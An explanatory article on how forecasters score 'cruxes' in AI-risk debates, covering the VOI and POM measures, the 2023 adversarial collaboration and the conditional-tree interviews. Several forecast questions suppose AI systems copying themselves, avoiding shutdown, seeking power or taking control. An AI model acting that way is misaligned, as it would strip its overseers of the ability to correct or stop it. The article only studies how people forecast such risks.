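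But neither Riley nor Flint believes the probability is 10%. Weighted by Riley's own 55%, the expected reduction in their disagreement is 2%, so Riley should expect the answer to make almost no difference. Weighted by Flint's 1%, it is 27%, so Flint should expect the answer to bring them noticeably closer. The published score falls between the two because of the rule used to combine their probabilities, and a different rule would give a different score.

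A negative VOD means that the two people should expect to disagree more after learning the answer. For example, Riley and a skeptic with the alias Claire forecast whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own catastrophe estimates by 2030. (Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Riley's estimate of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% in either case. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which makes the weight on it 4.8%. The more likely outcome would therefore move Riley further from Claire, and VOD is −10.33% of their present disagreement.

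Here too the result depends on whose probability is used as the weight. With Riley's own 20%, the expected gap is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 33.75 = 30 percentage points, the same as the present gap. The gaps must be equal because Claire's estimate doesn't change and Riley cannot consistently expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. The negative score comes from Claire's doubt that the researchers will change their minds, and doesn't mean that she and Riley would react to the news in opposite ways.

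Rosenberg and colleagues also express these percentages as changes in the gap between the estimates, but this conversion is only approximate. They report that Riley and Claire would be 33.1 points apart in expectation, 10.33% more than the present gap. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 32.9 points.

### Rare events and low estimates

An event that would greatly change a person's estimate can still have a low VOI, because VOI weights the change by how likely the person thinks the event is. Suppose Alice gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to an event that would raise her estimate from 20% to 90%. Its VOI is 0.0005, a ninth of the VOI of the event that would raise her estimate only to 28%. Rosenberg and colleagues separately list events that would sharply raise a person's estimate, whatever their probability, and call them "red flags". One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of escalating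 disasters caused by AI. It would have raised their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave it only about a 0.2% chance.

Which list is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which questions to follow until 2030 has good reason to prefer those with a high VOI, since they will probably learn nothing from a question that is almost certain to resolve as expected. Someone who wants to know what a skeptic would regard as dangerous can learn more from the red flags, even those the skeptic is nearly sure will never happen.

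The need for consistency also limits the chance that people with low estimates can assign to a large increase. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ending above 1%. Even a 10% chance of reaching exactly 1% would require the estimate to fall to zero in every other case.

Large falls are much less restricted than large rises. Someone at 20% can, without contradiction, expect an 89% chance of dropping to 10%, if the other 11% of cases would make catastrophe certain. So if concerned people expect that some piece of news will probably halve their estimates, and skeptics expect no comparable rise in theirs, the difference may come from arithmetic rather than from how open-minded each group is.

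The limit has a large effect on raw VOI. For a skeptic at 0.1%, even the most extreme case, a 10% chance of the estimate rising to 1% and a 90% chance of it falling to zero, has a VOI of only 0.0010. The oracle would have a VOI of just 0.0034 for the skeptic, less than the 0.0045 that Alice gets from an ordinary crux. As a share of each person's maximum, though, the skeptic's extreme case scores higher, at 29% compared with 2% for Alice's crux. Comparing raw scores between a skeptic and a concerned person mostly shows which of them was more uncertain to begin with.

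### Logarithms or percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of their forecasters were changing very small probabilities. They regard a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Raw VOI is still higher for the second change, with a divergence of 0.00146 against 0.00017 for the first. That is nearly nine times as large, compared with thirty times in percentage points, so logarithms reduce the imbalance. The first change scores higher, at 4.9% against 0.8%, only when each divergence is divided by the person's maximum.

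The choice of scale can also alter the ranking of two cruxes for the same person. Tomas, an invented forecaster at 10%, considers two events:

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 20% |
| Tomas's estimate if it does | 22% | 0.1% |
| Tomas's estimate if it does not | 7% | 12.5% |
| Average shift in percentage points | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| VOI | 0.0073 | 0.0098 |

Event A is the better crux when measured in percentage points, but event B scores about a third higher on VOI because it would make Tomas almost certain that catastrophe will not happen. Both rankings are reasonable. A government deciding how much to spend on a danger might care most about the change in percentage points, while someone trying to find out whether the danger exists at all might care more about event B.

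Researchers also have to choose how to combine scores across people. For each group of 11, Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes by the median VOI, which is the sixth-highest score when everyone answers. If six people say the answer would make no difference to them, the median is zero, even if the other five would change their estimates enormously. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute used the mean POM, which a single person can raise substantially. If one of eight forecasters has a POM of 48% and the other seven have zero, the mean is 6%.

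### What would move a belief and what formed it

All these scores measure what would change an estimate if new information arrived, which need not be what produced the estimate. The difference is clearest when someone is very confident.

Ines, another invented forecaster, calculates her estimate from one belief: that nobody will find a reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Call this C. She puts catastrophe at 40% if it is true and at 1% if it is false. The table shows her estimate and the crux's score at different levels of confidence in C:

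| Ines's probability for C | Her catastrophe estimate | POM of C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.5% | 28% |
| 90% | 36.1% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0% |

In the last row, 39 of her 40 points depend on the belief. Without it she would be at 1%. Yet its VOI is exactly zero, because she is certain that she already knows the answer:

VOI = 1 × D(0.40, 0.40) + 0 × D(0.01, 0.40) = 0

The more firmly Ines holds the belief, the more it contributes to her estimate and the lower it scores. A researcher who ranked her cruxes by VOI would put this one at the bottom, tied with questions she considers irrelevant. The researcher couldn't calculate P(U | not C) from her other answers, because the formula divides by 1 − P(C), which is zero here, and would have to ask her directly what she would think if C were false.

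People are probably this confident about many of the beliefs that matter most. If someone has never seriously doubted that intelligence brings power, or that societies respond to danger in time, that assumption may shape every forecast they make, but they will not list it among the questions they are waiting to have answered.

A question can also score highly without having played any part in forming the estimate. The best possible crux for U is U itself, with a POM of 100%, but its answer won't arrive until 2100, so it can't have formed anyone's estimate. Molly and Agrawal rule out cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of U, but this still allows questions whose answers would merely indicate how great the danger is. In the 2023 project, one of the highest-scoring questions for each group was whether people whose judgement the group trusted would change their minds. That news would matter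 because of whatever had changed their minds, which the question doesn't identify.

VOI also doesn't show which belief led to the other. Statisticians call it the mutual information of U and C, and it has the same value whichever of the two a person learns first. If Alice learned that catastrophe would happen, her probability for self-copying AI would rise from 35% to 49%. If she learned that it would not, that probability would fall to 31.5%. Putting these figures into the formula with U and C swapped gives 0.0045 again. Her score would be the same whether she became worried about catastrophe because she expected AI to copy itself or came to expect self-copying because she was already worried.

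Weighting the answers by someone else's probability for C can reveal some cruxes that a person's own certainty hides. Rosenberg and colleagues did this when they recalculated each group's scores with the other group's probabilities. If Ines's answers are weighted by the probability of a colleague who gives C even odds, her score rises from zero to 0.10, about a third of the maximum for someone at 40%. The score now identifies the belief that supports her estimate, because the colleague doubts it. If everyone in the study shares her certainty, swapping probabilities within the group will not reveal it.

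## What did the 2023 adversarial collaboration find?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap that the 2022 tournament had left open. The two sides might not have understood each other's arguments. They might expect different developments in AI by 2030, or expect much the same until 2030 and disagree about what comes later. Or they might disagree about something broader than AI, such as how far to trust a theoretical argument. The study ran in April and May 2023. The researchers published their full report in 2024 and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

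### Two groups chosen to disagree

All 11 members of the skeptical group had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, the researchers looked for people who would probably give more than 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely, including in the effective altruism community, which focuses on how to do the most good. All 11 recruits were experts, and several also had good records as forecasters.

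The gap between the groups is therefore large mostly because of how participants were recruited. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. In 2023, the two groups' starting medians were 0.10% and 25%, a 250-fold difference, though the question covered a slightly broader event. The study can show how two rather extreme camps reason, but its medians are a poor guide to what superforecasters or AI experts usually think.

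For the ultimate question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that held world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. A disaster that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually recovered.

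Over eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On each call, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. They also gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

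Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Thirty-three became ten-minute "flash" questions, and four became questions that participants considered for about an hour. Three of those four were versions of flash questions. All but one of the 37 questions concerned events by 2030.

### What two months of argument changed

| Catastrophe estimates | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end |
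|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The skeptics' estimates did not move in any clear direction. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, while another's appeared to change only because of a typing error in the original forecast. The median estimate rose slightly, but the mean fell.

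Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but debate with the skeptics doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Three cited how policymakers or the public were responding to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and prominent figures were calling for action. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had come to think it more likely that AI would take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

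The three who cited the policy response went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Their drops make up 38 of the roughly 51 percentage points by which the group's 11 estimates fell in total. But the project may have contributed even to these changes. The participant who went from 21% to 18% had been thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in their original forecast, and the project gave them a reason to do so. To separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news, the project would have needed a comparison group that made forecasts over the same two months without debating.

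Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in 2023 had little new evidence to discuss beyond each other's arguments and the news.

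The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments. After the project, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side. The concerned group's version of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for the danger are mostly theoretical. The skeptics described the concerned group's case nearly as well, listing rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI safe and commercial pressure to be careless. But they often included a precautionary argument that the concerned group rarely made, that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it is bad enough.

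Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding when they present their findings, but "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the researchers judged how well the summaries matched themselves, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The study is most informative about the criticism of the 2022 tournament that superforecasters would worry more once they had properly considered the case for AI risk. These skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and their estimates hardly changed.

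### What each group was waiting to learn

The table shows the groups' median forecasts for some of the leading cruxes. POM is how much information a person expects to get from the answer, as a share of the maximum possible. "Yes" is the estimated probability of catastrophe if the event happens, and "no" is the estimate if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: P(C) | Yes / no | POM | Skeptical: P(C) | Yes / no | POM |
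|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their catastrophe estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
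| Superforecasters' median catastrophe estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least 90% that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusts. The concerned group would also learn a little if the superforecasters changed their minds, but the median skeptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers did. The groups' five highest-scoring cruxes otherwise had nothing in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether anyone could make AI safe, while the skeptics were more interested in whether a technology could kill everyone and whether AI systems would seek power.

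The medians in a row do not describe any one person. Someone who held the concerned group's median views on the evaluators' question would have a POM of about 0.05%, because 25% and 22.8% are close together. The actual median POM is 1.35% because individuals expected to change their estimates by much more, some upward and others downward. If the evaluators found these capabilities, Riley would go up to 35% and Ume would drop to 3%.

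Participants also differed on which questions mattered most to them. Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's highest-scoring crux among the questions due to be settled by 2030. The median POM for these was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics, compared with 2.43% and 1.15% for the groups' top cruxes in the table. The individual figures are probably somewhat too high, because the highest of up to 36 rough scores will often be one inflated by rounding or a hasty answer.

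Six cruxes had a median score of zero in both groups:

- The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- AI alone writes five review articles in reputable journals and five top-ten apps.
- The US government requires tests of AI systems before release.
- Democrats and Republicans become sharply divided over whether AI is a priority.
- Researchers publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems adopting "convergent instrumental subgoals", aims such as acquiring resources that would help with almost any other goal.
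- At least 40% of a panel of experts from other fields agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such aims.

The study's public data and code archive, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, includes an example of one person's zero score on a different question. Eve, a skeptic who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3%, gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in major cyberattacks by 2030, and would keep the 3% estimate if it did.

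The zero for economic growth is surprising because people who debate AI risk often discuss AI's effect on the economy. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and many thought 4% growth would be unremarkable, since the United States had achieved it in the late 1990s. In other cases, the wording may have been the problem. Both groups considered instrumental subgoals important, but one participant thought they would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the result would depend entirely on who decided what counted as a demonstration.

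The question that divided Vincent and Stella, about growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, was the only one that extended beyond 2030. It had the concerned group's highest score, a POM of 8.93%. Yet participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Across both groups, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

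### Why one crux closes 5% of the gap, or 23%

The evaluators' question was the best shared crux. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each of the 11 concerned participants with each of the 11 skeptics, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much each question should reduce each pair's disagreement. For 49 pairs, one of the two versions of the evaluators' question was the most helpful crux that would be settled by 2030. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

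The study's main result about shared cruxes is that the best one, whether evaluators find dangerous AI capabilities, closes about 5% of the gap. That figure comes from the median pair for this question, Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake's estimate would barely move whatever the evaluators found. Yael's would rise to 30.5% if they found dangerous capabilities and fall to 19.4% if they did not. Under the study's scoring method, the expected reduction in their disagreement is 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a gap of 21.48 points (weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7).

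Riley and Flint's figure for the same question is 23%. They were the middle members of their own groups when the researchers ranked participants by how much they expected to learn from it, but two people who are typical of their groups need not make a typical pair. The changes in disagreement below, which follow from the published forecasts, show where the difference comes from:

| | Blake and Yael | Flint and Riley |
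|---|---|---|
| Their probabilities that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% and 31.5% | 1% and 55% |
| Combined probability used in the score | 22% | 10% |
| Change in disagreement if they do | +41% | +19% |
| Change in disagreement if they do not | −19% | −28% |
| Expected change | −5% | −23% |

Riley thinks the evaluators will probably find these capabilities, so a negative result would surprise Riley more than it would Yael and would lower Riley's estimate more. Flint is nearly certain that they will find nothing, which puts 90% of the weight on that result. If Flint had given 15%, as Blake did, and the other forecasts had stayed the same, the expected reduction would have been about 13%.

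A high figure for one pair is weak evidence about the groups. Learning whether an AI system would, without being asked, write and deploy software that is better at writing AI is expected to reduce the disagreement between Pascal and Ash by 22%, but the median pair's by only 1.6%. The 5% figure is a better summary of the evaluators' question, although it doesn't show that some pairs should expect to end up further apart.

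Most of the expected agreement behind the 5% figure comes from cases in which the evaluators find nothing and the concerned participants become less worried, rather than from both sides moving toward each other. A positive result would make most of the skeptics more worried, but it would often increase their concerned counterparts' worry by more. As with Riley and Flint, the expected change in the gap also depends on whose probability is used to weight the outcomes. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's probability and shrinks by nearly two points with Blake's.

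Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations about what will happen by 2030 do not explain most of the disagreement. Their evidence supports this for the individual events they asked about, but not for combinations of those events.

### Longer periods and broader disasters

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about outcomes over the next thousand years. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

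The skeptics expected a long delay for several reasons. AI might leave a long tail of important tasks that only people could do, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. It might lack the physical skills needed to control resources, or people might choose not to use it widely. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that such powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development and could act through people or computer networks without robots.

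The groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

| Probability of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

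The last row gives the often-quoted result that the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. Adding up the first three rows gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics. The totals differ because medians of separate answers need not add up, and the ten-point difference between the groups is too small to mean much.

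This survey changed both the event and the period, so its results don't show that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will arrive. On the ultimate question, the groups ended the project 20 percentage points apart, with the concerned median about 170 times the skeptical one. Broadening the event while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts that ratio to less than five but widens the gap to 27 points. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the gap to ten points and the ratio to 1.3. The longer period therefore explains all of the narrowing in percentage points, but most of the narrowing in ratio comes from counting disasters that fall short of extinction.

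The groups still disagreed widely when asked about a slightly less extreme disaster. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics clearly doubted more than AI's ability to kill the last survivors.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four long-term beliefs as key drivers of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything that matters, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The evidence that these beliefs drive the disagreement is limited. The researchers identified them largely from participants' own explanations, and because they chose the groups for their opposing estimates, a difference in belief between the groups shows only a correlation. A conditional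 forecast could test whether a belief about timing is a crux, for example by asking skeptics how likely catastrophe would be if AI displaced humans by 2045. The researchers did not include such a question among the cruxes.

The researchers also collected conditional forecasts about explosive growth by 2070, which had a median probability of 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. If the groups swapped those medians, the concerned group's estimate of AI catastrophe would be about 20%, and the skeptics' would rise only to about 0.3%. This calculation is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people, but it suggests that different expectations about growth explain very little of the gap between the groups.

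### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Both groups demanded strong evidence for extraordinary claims, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought the rapid extinction of a widespread species would be extraordinary. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, so they thought it would be extraordinary for people to remain safe alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

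The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems and doubted that a long theoretical argument could predict the future. Concerned participants thought past trends were a poor guide to something unprecedented and gave more weight to theory. This may be why a theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 2% but leave the skeptics' unchanged. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had found a solution, so the skeptics' response could also reflect distrust of that panel.

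The question about the five alignment researchers provides the clearest numerical evidence of this distrust. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said they would not change their estimates if the researchers halved theirs. Gus explained that the researchers thought very differently from him, so if they could not persuade him now, he saw little reason to follow them later.

The evidence fits a difference in worldview, but the study did not measure participants' general beliefs about history, theory or social change, or test whether those beliefs predicted their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues offer observations from the debates and say that a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. They also raise personality as a possible explanation. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might indicate greater conscientiousness, but participants' training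 and the people they work with could also matter.

### How firm are the rankings?

With 11 people in each group, one or two unusual answers can change a median, and many medians are based on fewer than 11 answers. The researchers received 647 sets of forecasts, about four fifths of the 814 they would have received if all 22 participants had answered all 37 questions. Even if the 11 people in a group had been drawn at random from a larger population, a roughly 93% confidence interval for that population's median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. These participants were not a random sample, so the uncertainty about other skeptics or other concerned experts is even greater.

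When Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for chance in an uncertainty analysis, only a few cruxes, including the highest-ranked ones, kept their positions. Many of the others were statistically indistinguishable, so the difference between ranking 12th and 18th means little. The consistency checks on the conditional forecasts can't settle the order either, because they remove impossible answers but not careless ones.

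The questions that participants answered twice provide a more direct test. The concerned group's median probability that the evaluators would find dangerous capabilities was 40% in the ten-minute version of that question and 25% in the hour-long version. The skeptics gave 1% both times, but the question ranked 17th for them in the shorter version and eighth in the longer one. Its value as a shared crux was much more stable, with expected reductions in disagreement of 5.69% and 5.35%, the two highest figures for any question.

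The groups' answers about regulation were far less stable. A flash question asked whether the United States would be implementing at least four of 12 AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy by 2030. The concerned group's median was 65% and the skeptics' was 15%. The longer question raised the requirement to five policies, which should have made a positive answer less likely. The concerned group's median fell to 36%, but the skeptics' rose to 50%. The answer to the flash question was expected to leave the middle pair 7% further apart, more than for any other 2030 question except the one about alignment researchers. The answer to the longer question was expected to make almost no difference.

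## Where do candidate cruxes come from, and could the important ones be missed?

Scoring methods such as VOI can rank only the questions that people propose, so they can't identify a crux that everyone overlooked. In the 2023 collaboration, participants and researchers proposed candidate cruxes as they argued. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also tried to search more systematically by interviewing experts one at a time and arranging their answers as "conditional trees".

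### How a conditional tree works

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain the idea. A tree starts from an outcome decades away and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The probability of each event depends on how the earlier ones turned out. In their illustration, the outcome is an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070:

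| AI strong at software engineering by 2030? | World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2045? | Chance of this path | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 27.5% | 8% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives an overall probability of 7.4%. Someone with these beliefs would move to 13.4% if they learned that AI had become strong at software engineering, and to 1.4% if they learned that it had not. That makes the first question a strong crux, with a POM of about 11%. Karger and colleagues contrast this tree with one that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The later probabilities in that tree are the same whether they win or lose, so learning the answer would not change the overall estimate.

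One proposed way to score a question is to take the gap between the average forecasts under its two possible answers and divide it by how much forecasters still disagree under each answer. A question scores badly on this measure if its answer would move people in opposite directions, even if each of them would learn a lot from it.

Karger and colleagues also want a tree to cover every important path to the outcome. They acknowledge that nobody has an objective way to check whether informed observers are picking the right warning signs, and suggest that independent teams of forecasters judge each other's trees. The teams can catch branches that one of them forgot, but they will still miss any branch that nobody has thought of.

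### From 24 interviews to 13 questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The ultimate question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. After giving an estimate, each interviewee looked for an event that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, given any earlier events in the tree. Most interviews traced a path of increasingly strong signs of danger, at first for 2030, 2050 and 2070 and later for dates the interviewee chose. The interviewers did not ask whether an event would help cause extinction or only indicate that the danger was high.

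These instructions ruled out some candidates. The 10% minimum excludes many of the rare events that Rosenberg and colleagues called red flags, and people asked to look for growing danger have little reason to mention good news. Metaculus avoided the second problem in a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Metaculus staff described four possible states of the world in 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead to each.

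The choice of interviewees narrowed the search further. McCaslin and colleagues wanted people with both high and low estimates, and with different views on how soon powerful AI would arrive. But they found their experts through their funder and their own contacts. Of the 21, 13 put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. They added the three superforecasters to represent lower estimates. The resulting questions mostly reflect the signs that people worried about AI were watching for.

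The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to study closely. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. To save the experts' time, five colleagues who knew their views well ranked questions on their behalf, but for the 2030 questions, these rankings were roughly the opposite of the scores the experts later gave. A question about AI systems buying goods and services on their own got the experts' second-highest score among the 2030 questions, though the researchers had drawn it at random from the bottom half of the list.

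The researchers also dropped a question about AI killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively. They later restored it, and it received the superforecasters' highest score. Important questions may therefore remain among the 62 that nobody assessed in detail.

Other cruxes probably never came up. One member of the team compared 31 ideas about alignment from the interviews with questions already on forecasting platforms, and judged that the existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of the ideas. Because the interviews and the platforms overlapped so little, a third search would probably find more.

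### Nine times as informative as what?

To test the method, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a platform where people bet play money. Seven or eight superforecasters each spent about 20 minutes scoring each question. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews had an average POM of about 1.2%, nine times the average for the popular ones. The p-value was .025, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative. The ratio was eleven for questions with later dates, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

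One person's answer accounts for a good part of the 2030 result. The top question for that year was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. One superforecaster thought this had a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a POM of 25%. The other seven had an average POM of about 0.5%. Without that answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls to about 0.8%, and the ninefold advantage becomes roughly sixfold.

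McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in the average because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but eight people are too few to show how big the faction is. Even if the eight were a random sample, one outlier among them would be consistent with a faction of anywhere from under 1% to about half of all similar forecasters.

The way the researchers selected the questions also favours the interviews. They chose most of the interview questions because these had done well in the first round, when the same superforecasters were among the judges. They chose the platform questions for their popularity, from a pool of about 265. A fairer test would have filtered both lists for informativeness. The researchers drew only two interview questions at random from the bottom half, and these averaged 0.14%, about the same as the 0.12% average for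 the ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the filtering, rather than the interviews, may have produced much of the interview questions' advantage.

The ninefold figure also describes only the people who did the scoring. These superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% on average, while most of the people who had proposed the questions were far more worried. Eleven concerned experts, who averaged 16.8%, scored some of the same questions, with four to six of them answering each one. Their average scores were very different:

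| Question | Superforecasters' POM | Experts' POM |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that is both generally capable and aligned exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI investment is high and safety efforts are weak by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (a popular Metaculus question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI shuts many people out of accounts, elections or other services by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
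| Experts judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |

For the experts, the Metaculus question about human intelligence scored higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they assessed. They assessed only one other platform question, so the study can't show whether the interviews produced better questions for people like the interviewees. It also can't establish the order within either column, because no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

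The experts expected to learn more from the later questions, which had an average POM of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for questions due by 2030 (p = .043). If this result holds in larger samples, a study that asks mainly about the next few years, as the 2023 collaboration did, will miss much of what concerned experts consider informative.

### Four bad signs at once

The 2023 collaboration left open whether several surprises together could bring the two camps into agreement. In early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes-or-no answers to four questions. Three were about people losing access to services, extinction-level pathogens, and the million deaths with an ineffective response. The fourth was whether developers would shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it had sought power, for example by acquiring resources or manipulating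 people.

By then, the group's average estimate of extinction was 0.94%, largely because one person had moved from 1% to 4.2%. The average would rise to 6.21% if both the pathogens and the deaths came about, and the superforecasters gave that combination a 2.82% chance. It would rise to about 10%, or 10.7 times its starting value, if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

So even four alarming developments together would leave these superforecasters below the 16.8% that the experts already gave, and they might also raise the experts' estimates. A combination of events could narrow the gap much more than any single one, but these four would probably not close it.

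### The questions on public platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute put four of its indicator questions on public platforms in August 2024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series also includes four conditional pairs, which ask for the probability of extinction if an indicator comes true and if it does not. Manifold has the same kind of pairs in its market *Conditional on the following events*. The prices below are from May 2026:

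| Indicator | Superforecasters' probability in the study | Extinction if yes, on Manifold | Extinction if no, on Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of services by 2030 | 16% | 34% | 8% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 45% | 13% |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is insufficient | 6% | 66% | 4% |

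Hardly anyone has traded on these pairs, and the prices are inconsistent. The second row implies that the overall chance of extinction is at most 13%, and the third implies that it is at least 13%. Both could hold only if traders were certain that no such shutdown would happen. But traders gave it a 66% chance in Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, which would make the overall chance of extinction 34%.

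More people have forecast on Metaculus, though still not many. In October 2025, 76 forecasters put the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), at 2%. Metaculus also had earlier forecasts on two of the indicators. In January 2025, 16 people put *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* at 7.9%, and in October 2024, 12 people put the question on a shutdown for power-seeking before 2050 at 70%.

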